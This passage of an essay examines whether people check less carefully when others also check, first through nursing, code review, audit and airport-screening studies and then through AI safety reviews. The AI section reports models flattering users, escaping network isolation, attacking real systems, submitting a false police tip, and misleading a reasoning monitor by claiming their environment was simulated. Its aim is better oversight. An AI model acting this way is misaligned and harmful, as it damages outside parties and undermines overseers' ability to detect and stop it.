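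In the Berlin monitoring experiments, people who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) mentions another experiment in which filming people as they searched helped them find more targets but did not remove the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Being identifiable can make people try harder, but it does not eliminate every cause of inattention.

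Employers can easily log who opened a file and for how long, but such a log can fail to show a lapse in attention. Mouse records failed to show one when people inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked. Recording which faults each person misses is more informative, but an employer can do this only if someone finds those faults later.

### Answering for the result

Accountability goes further than identifiability because people expect to have to justify what they did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in 2000 with students who used an unreliable computer aid in a flight simulator. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors caused by trusting the computer. Those who were accountable for other parts of the task did not benefit in the same way. A hospital that holds nurses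 accountable for finishing the medication round on time shouldn't expect them to check doses more carefully.

By contrast, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because they already felt so responsible that an experimenter could add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but this may be because conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more.

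The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the research with Jennifer Lerner in 1999, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Double checks often break these conditions. A nurse who has heard her colleague's answer knows which conclusion he would like, and agreeing is the easiest way to satisfy him. *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation with advertising professionals, found that accountability can lead people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answer to, even if other information is more accurate. Besides preventing anchoring, blinding may therefore help by keeping the second checker from knowing which answer the first would like.

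It also matters whether people answer for how they work or for how things turn out. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, compare the two approaches for intelligence analysts. People judged on process can end up following the rules as a ritual, while judging people by outcomes can punish bad luck and encourage manipulation. At the food company Heinz, managers who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year changed the timing of shipments to produce those increases. Similarly, a checker judged by the share of faults found could volunteer for items whose faults are easy to find.

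Holding checkers accountable for both process and outcome may work better than holding them accountable for only one. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a study of forecasters, found that those accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes. When a second nurse double-checks a dose, this would mean asking whether she did her own calculation and also counting the wrong doses she missed. Forecasting is a different task, though, so this is only a suggestion.

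Accountability can also change how readily people raise an alarm without making them better at recognising faults. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with three equally skilled forecasters who need different amounts of evidence before they conclude that a country is building nuclear weapons. In the standard statistical model of such judgements, a checker who finds 70% of faults and wrongly flags 16% of sound items could find 84% of faults by flagging items more readily, but would then wrongly flag 30% of sound ones. That may be worthwhile if missed faults are dangerous, but it isn't greater vigilance. A test of accountability should therefore count false alarms as well as faults found.

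### Assigning one reviewer by name

The largest workplace trial of a remedy took place at Meta, which owns Facebook. At least one colleague must accept a programmer's change before it goes into Meta's software. The programmer can ask a particular person or a whole team to review it. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that team requests were slow because each member thought "someone else will probably review this".

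Researchers randomly divided about 12,500 programmers into two groups. In one group, review requests to teams went out as usual. In the other, software also assigned the review to one person, chosen at random from the three colleagues it ranked as most suitable. Changes in the second group spent 11.6% less time in review, including time waiting for a reviewer but not time when the programmer was making corrections.

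The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly between the groups. Naming a reviewer therefore seems to have made someone start sooner, without making them rush or look longer. This fits the volunteer's dilemma, in which people know that something needs doing but wait for someone else to do it. The result is weaker evidence about vigilance, because Rigby and colleagues did not count the faults reviewers found or missed.

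One programmer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in the time taken by changes that already had an individual reviewer.

Choosing the right person can still be hard. In a separate trial with 28,000 programmers, Meta's software moved less busy colleagues up its list of suggested reviewers. Programmers chose the top suggestion for about 20% of changes, down from 30%, because the least busy person often lacked the necessary expertise. An employer who assigns whoever is free may get a prompt review from someone who can't recognise the fault.

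### Publishing the auditor's name

Audit regulators have tried publicly identifying the partner in charge of an audit. Since 2009, the partner who leads a British company's audit has had to sign the report in their own name as well as on behalf of the firm. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that measures of audit quality improved and fees rose after the change. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (Liu, 2017) found that financial analysts were also better informed, partly because audits had improved. But a study of a similar rule in the Netherlands found no substantial change in audit quality.

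In 2017, the United States began requiring audit firms to name the partner. Several measures of audit quality improved in the first year, but they could have improved without the rule, so *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the affected companies with two other groups. Companies in the first group had already named their audit partners in shareholder meeting materials, so the rule changed little for them. Companies in the second had received their audit reports shortly before the rule took effect.

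With these comparisons, eight of nine quality measures showed no significant effect. The ninth suggested that companies had become quicker to recognise bad news in their accounts. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but the change relative to the other group was not significant. These results make large improvements in the first year unlikely, but modest ones are still possible.

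Chan Li worked on both the British and the American study, and both used comparison groups, so a difference in care alone doesn't explain why their results disagree. The difference in rules may matter, because British partners sign the report itself, while American firms name the partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the report becomes public. American partners also face more lawsuits and closer inspection than British ones, so they may have felt accountable already. The large audit firms made that argument when they opposed the rule.

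Like the research on joint audits, these studies rely on indirect signs of quality, such as unexplained profits. Higher fees are also ambiguous, because they could pay for useful extra work or for unnecessary procedures that protect the partner from blame.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, applies a similar idea to executives. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. This should make it harder for executives to say that each thought another was in charge. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020, most firms it surveyed said behaviour had improved. I give this little weight, because firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. The regime also covered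 all banks from the start, which left no similar British banks for comparison.

### Planting faults

Airports can find out what screeners miss by using software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software shows whether it planted the threat. The screener then has to inspect the bag again without the false image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, because real threats are so rare.

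Screeners' scores on planted images reflect how well they find real objects. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

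Scoring people fairly requires many planted faults. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison if the images were difficult enough. Decisions about individuals, such as ordering someone to retrain, required an average of 214. At this airport's planted-image rate of 2.9%, a screener would have to inspect about 7,400 bags to see 214.

Few other checkers handle so many items. If faults were planted at the same rate, someone who checks 1,000 items in six months would see only 29 of them. If she found 80% of those, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 65% to 95%. An employer could still pool the results of a whole department, or use planted faults to compare two procedures.

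The airport's scores rose over the four years, which could mean that screeners improved or that they learned to recognise the images. Screeners at another airport considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. The method could also create a new kind of reliance, because a screener who raises an alarm and learns that the software planted nothing may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

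Every screener in the airport study saw planted images, so the study can't show whether planting them helps people find more real threats. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. In one part of the session, the researchers mixed in extra pictures that always contained a target, and told students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the other targets, with no increase in false alarms.

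A later experiment with 32 students tracked their eye movements as they looked for either a T or an O. The results for the ordinary pictures show what the planted ones changed:

| | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Targets missed because the student never looked at them | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Shapes inspected in pictures with no target | 16.5 of 24 | 16.8 of 24 |
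| Time spent on pictures with no target | 7.0 seconds | 6.9 seconds |

The students found more targets without searching more of each picture. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the researchers planted most often. In another experiment, where every planted target was the same letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other one. Planted faults may therefore do little to help people find other kinds of fault.

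Planting targets may also help less in airports than it did in the laboratory. In the eye-tracking experiment, it raised the share of pictures with a target from 20% to 40%, while airports plant threats in only a few bags in a hundred. A final experiment suggested that students improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

Planting faults is safest when the fault exists only on a screen. A hospital that put a wrong dose in a real syringe would need a reliable way to stop the dose from reaching the patient if both nurses missed the error.

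### What individual blame can cost

Someone who expects punishment for a mistake has a reason to hide it. A nurse who realises she let a wrong dose through may ask a colleague to correct it quietly, and the hospital then loses the chance to fix a confusing label. Reported errors would fall, making the punishment policy look successful. Counting errors through observers or planted faults avoids this problem because neither relies on people to report themselves.

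Blame can also discourage people from helping one another. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts judged on their own results might hoard information or even sabotage colleagues, and they suggest judging the team's results to reduce this danger. But judging only the team led to loafing in the Berlin monitoring experiments, so this remedy may make people less vigilant again. Rewarding people for faults they report, including their own, might avoid some of this conflict, but none of these studies tested it.

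Giving one person responsibility also creates a weakness, because that person may be busy, mistaken or away, as was the Boeing worker who normally opened door plugs. Meta's arrangement offers some protection, since the whole team could still review a change after the software named one member.

However, the others may do less once they know who is responsible. Suppose two people would each find 70% of faults alone but only 57% each when they share the job, which gives about 82% together. Naming one of them as the owner might bring her back to 70%. The pair would then improve on 82% only if the other person still found more than about 38% of faults. If he stopped checking altogether, they would find only 70% between them. Rigby and colleagues did not report whether the rest of the team looked at fewer changes after the software named a reviewer.

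## Are safety reviews of new AI models exposed to the same problem?

At leading AI companies, several teams examine a new model before release, and each team knows about the others. Nurses and laboratory participants sometimes checked less carefully under similar conditions. But the best-known failures of these reviews are more clearly explained by other causes, such as a missing test, a board that nobody consulted and a warning that the company overruled. No company seems to have published data comparing how hard its reviewers work with and without later checks.

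### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is the most detailed recent description of a release process. According to a Japanese news report about it (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), OpenAI takes each model through three stages. Staff first train and test it on computers with no internet connection. Employees then use it for real work, when it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Finally, OpenAI offers it to the public. A safety review must assess both the model and the safeguards around it before the model moves to the next stage.

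Red teams do part of the testing. These are people or systems assigned to find a product's faults by attacking it before others do. OpenAI's red teams include groups of its strongest models, which try to break out of the isolated computers.

| Check | Who does it | What they know from earlier checks | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests and red teams | Safety staff and AI systems | Little, because they come first | Supply evidence |
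| Internal use | Employees, with monitors watching the model | That the model has passed a review | Supplies evidence |
| Outside tests, for the most capable models | Independent organisations | Whatever the company shares | Can warn, but not veto |
| Safety Advisory Group | Senior staff from several teams | Test results | Recommends safeguards |
| Executive decision | OpenAI's leadership | The group's recommendation | Approves or rejects |
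| Board committee | Directors | Briefings from executives | Can delay a release |
| Monitoring after release | AI agents and human investigators | Alerts from internal use | Can act against misuse once the model is out |

The division of power among the advisory group, the executives and the directors comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and a 2024 announcement that the board committee could delay releases. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, but the November account still includes the advisory group and the committee.

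Other companies also make this decision internally. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been rewritten, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* requires one of the company's governance bodies to accept the safety argument before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. None of these documents gives an outside evaluator a veto.

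The laboratory evidence suggests that if reviewers relax, they will do so towards the end of this sequence. The first testers know that others will follow, but those others will see their work, which kept first inspectors careful in the Berlin experiments. The advisory group and the executives mostly read other people's conclusions. If those conclusions have been reliable for years, these later reviewers are in the same position as the second inspectors who checked less. They may also have little time. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that human review can be oversight in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The paper bases this argument on how such systems work and did not measure any reviewers.

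### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained how the update had passed review. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and so no score to weigh against the good results. It decided to launch the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

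OpenAI overruled a warning here, and the missing test made that easier. The expert testers were evidently paying attention. A tester might still have worded a complaint mildly because so many other people were checking the model, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests this.

The trial with users was also a weaker check than it seemed. While training the update, OpenAI made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, which it acknowledged can favour agreeable answers. It then tested the update partly by checking whether users liked it. A model that had learned to please people would do well in that trial, so probably neither the training nor the trial penalised excessive agreeableness. The expert testers could notice the problem because they were judging the model's manner.

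OpenAI promised to block future launches because of such impressions, even when the numbers look good. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters, goes further and argues that organisations should accept and reward "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers. This would probably delay some harmless updates, since testers are bound to have misgivings about those too.

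### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major new models before either company used them publicly. In June 2024, the *New York Times* reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that the test had used the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

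If so, Microsoft bypassed the check, and how careful the board's members were made no difference. The aircraft door plug in Oregon was a similar case, because nobody created the record that should have triggered its inspection. Adding members to the board would not have helped, but a technical lock might have, like the banking software that holds a payment until a second person releases it.

Someone at Microsoft may have thought a small trial could go ahead because the board would review the product before its full launch. That person would have been relying on a later check, but the public accounts don't explain the decision.

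### Safety tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during safety tests. In a longer assessment that September, it described four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on a fictional target's machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to get into a security company's database.

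Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Each may have assumed that the other had closed it, which would be close to diffusion of responsibility. But people can also misunderstand an instruction without relying on anyone else. Unclear duties are enough to explain what happened, as with the Black Hawk shootdown. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners to meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

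Anthropic also acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed that a model might behave this badly. The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. When they later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, a single run would probably have exposed the problem, and two would have had a 96% chance of doing so. Running this test would have helped much more than putting greater effort into the existing ones, although the right test is far easier to design after an accident.

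One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Staff had earlier scanned about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which they believed Claude could have had internet access, but the AI agent they used to find these transcripts had missed some. Staff discovered the gap while gathering transcripts for an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, so the outside check helped before METR had found anything. Staff may have taken more care because an outsider would see their work, or they may have noticed the gap simply because they had to handle the files again.

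Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### The false tip about a murder

In another automated test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact details blank and submitted the form.

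The police received the tip on 18 July, marked it as spam and did not investigate it. Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped the tip with other cases in which Claude had exploited software flaws or got around restrictions on data. The company judged that all of them had minimal real-world impact.

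Missing checks explain the long delay better than an inattentive reviewer does. The published accounts mention no reviewer who looked at this run and missed the problem. The model was instructed not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic also evidently had no monitor that could recognise a false tip as the model sent it.

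Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all of the reported cases in its tests. A tool should catch the cases it was designed around, so the tests are little evidence of whether these tools would block an unfamiliar one. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

### When a monitor believes the model it is checking

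Some monitors at AI companies are themselves AI models, which read what another model has done and raise an alarm. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three hacking incidents it had studied closely. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught such behaviour reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such monitor, which stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

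Another kind of monitor reads a model's written reasoning afterwards. It would have caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. That model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and found no real harm. This looks like anchoring, as in a primed double check, which can happen without any drop in effort.

Anthropic also ran something close to an independent double check. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the original had received from the computers it was attacking, one at a time and without the earlier reasoning. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the computers were real. This suggests that companies should have at least one monitor that sees a model's actions but not its explanations. They would still want another that reads the explanations, because models sometimes write that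 they intend to cheat.

Human reviewers may soon face a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue certain kinds of advanced training. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A written argument makes weak steps easier to find, but the reviewer also sees the author's answer first, in its most persuasive form. A company could reduce this danger by having a second reviewer list the main risks, and the evidence needed to dismiss them, before reading the document.

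### Do several safeguards fail separately?

OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection. It trains models to behave as intended, restricts what they can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what happens. If one fails, the others are supposed to prevent or limit the harm.

Layered safeguards worked in part on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training got around its network isolation through a flaw in the settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The work also now stops automatically when monitors detect a connection, which matters more because it doesn't depend on how long people take to give the order.

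Two months earlier, several safeguards had failed in a worse incident. During an internal hacking test, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be separated from one another as well as from the internet. They used a single internal service for downloading software both to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, so the two barriers were less independent than they might have looked.

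OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. It now monitors them in almost all settings, including every internal use where they have tools. If managers had monitored less because they trusted the isolation, that would be overcompensation, as with the unrepaired cameras at the Y-12 nuclear site. But they may have had other reasons for monitoring less, such as cost.

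The chance that two safeguards both fail depends heavily on whether the same models defeat both. Suppose isolation fails in 1% of escape attempts and monitors miss 10% of escapes. If the failures are unrelated, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. But a model clever enough to escape may also be better at avoiding notice. If monitors miss half of escapes, one attempt in 200 succeeds unnoticed. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities in this way and then ignore the risk, and that the multiplication gives them a false sense of control.

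### Rules that add more checkers

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a double check when a system identifies someone at a distance, for instance by matching a face on a camera to a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so it may not cover some of the most important users.

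This rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, along with other requirements for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027.

Either person can stop a false match, so each has some reason to leave the hard work to the other. They may also make the same mistakes, because the software picks out faces that look alike. If each person wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. With what the THERP handbook calls high dependence, both accept 5.5%. The word "separately" should discourage the two from discussing the match, but it doesn't clearly stop the second person from seeing the first one's verdict. The rule requires reviewers to have authority, as Kasneci and Kasneci would want, but doesn't guarantee them enough time.

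Companies can also hire outside auditors voluntarily. But auditors whom a company selects and pays may hesitate to displease it. If the company asks them only to read what its safety team has written, they could be like the British Midland auditors, who checked signatures but seldom watched anyone work.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from artificial intelligence* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed a clearer division of duties, adapted from a model that many other industries use. The first line is the teams that build a product, who are responsible for managing its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the first two are working and reports directly to the board of directors. Schuett argued that this could close gaps between teams and help directors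 oversee executives.

Internal auditors in this scheme check whether people did the safety tests properly, rather than repeating the tests, so neither group can assume that the other is doing the same job. At the time of the GPT-4o update, an auditor might have asked which kinds of bad behaviour had no release test. At Microsoft, an auditor could have compared the list of models in public trials with the board's approvals.

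Schuett also warned in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as its auditors' ability to recognise poor practices. AI companies may struggle to find capable auditors, since few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

### The case for more layers

Many of the checks on a new model look for different problems rather than duplicating one another. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, described one team that looks for dangerous capabilities and others that study whether models are reliable and follow human intentions. Further teams monitor how people use released models and report what they learn to the earlier teams. A specialist in biological weapons and a specialist in flattery can't easily free-ride on each other, because neither can do the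 other's work. The danger is a fault that no team is responsible for, as was apparently the case with flattery in April 2025. Assigning a specialist to such a fault would help more than adding another general reviewer.

Outside reviewers have less reason than a company's own staff to approve a model. METR's staff lose nothing if Anthropic releases a model a month late, while an Anthropic executive may have promised it to customers. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it. After the false police tip, Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's centre for AI standards, said the disclosures showed a need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

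But outside tests can come too late to protect against internal use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (November 2025) published companies' answers on whether outsiders finished their safety tests before or after employees began using a model widely. One answer was before, another was partly before and another was after. When outside tests come afterwards, only the company's own checks are in place while the model works with the company's source code and private messages.

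An extra safety layer can also cause an accident. Anthropic's models attacked real companies during exercises that an outside partner had built to make the models safer. Sagan's example of a spare jet engine that explodes fits this case better than his argument about shirking. Testing should still continue, since the exercises revealed a willingness to do harm that the internal audits had missed. But each new test needs its own safeguards, and each new partner needs to know which safeguards it is responsible for.

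### How a laboratory could measure its reviewers' effort

AI companies could study whether reviewers relax when they know other checks follow more easily than hospitals can, because software can record much of a reviewer's work, including which transcripts they opened, which tests they reran and how long they spent. They could also plant faults and see which ones reviewers miss.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. The exercise did not test whether auditors search less carefully when they expect others to search too.

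To test that, a company could take several hundred transcripts from old evaluations and plant faults in some of them, such as a model using an internet connection it was not supposed to have or a summary that leaves out a failed test. The company would assign batches of transcripts to reviewers at random, telling them for some batches that their decision was final and for others that two more teams would check their work. It should make both statements true, because reviewers who discovered a deception would distrust the next experiment.

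The company could also show some reviewers an earlier verdict on each transcript and hide it from others. A reviewer who does worse only after seeing a verdict is probably anchoring on it or trusting the person who gave it. If reviewers open fewer files and miss more faults just because they know others will follow, that would be direct evidence of social loafing. The researchers should count false alarms too, in case people who believe they are the last check flag everything.

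If reviewers find 70% of planted faults when nobody else will check and 57% when others will, the company would need about 215 planted faults in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thirty reviewers could provide this if each saw eight in each condition, mixed in with many ordinary transcripts. Giving each reviewer only one kind of batch per week would make it harder for them to save effort for the transcripts that nobody else will check. Someone outside the review would have to keep a list of the planted faults so that none of them affected a real release decision.

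The same experiment would be much cheaper with AI monitors. A company could run a monitor on the same transcripts thousands of times, with and without a sentence stating that people will check its results. If the monitor ran fewer tests or missed more faults with the sentence, the company could remove it. The company could not remove the same information from human reviewers who already know how releases work.

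Planting faults tests only how well people find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. For example, if OpenAI had run this experiment before April 2025, it might not have included any flattering answers.
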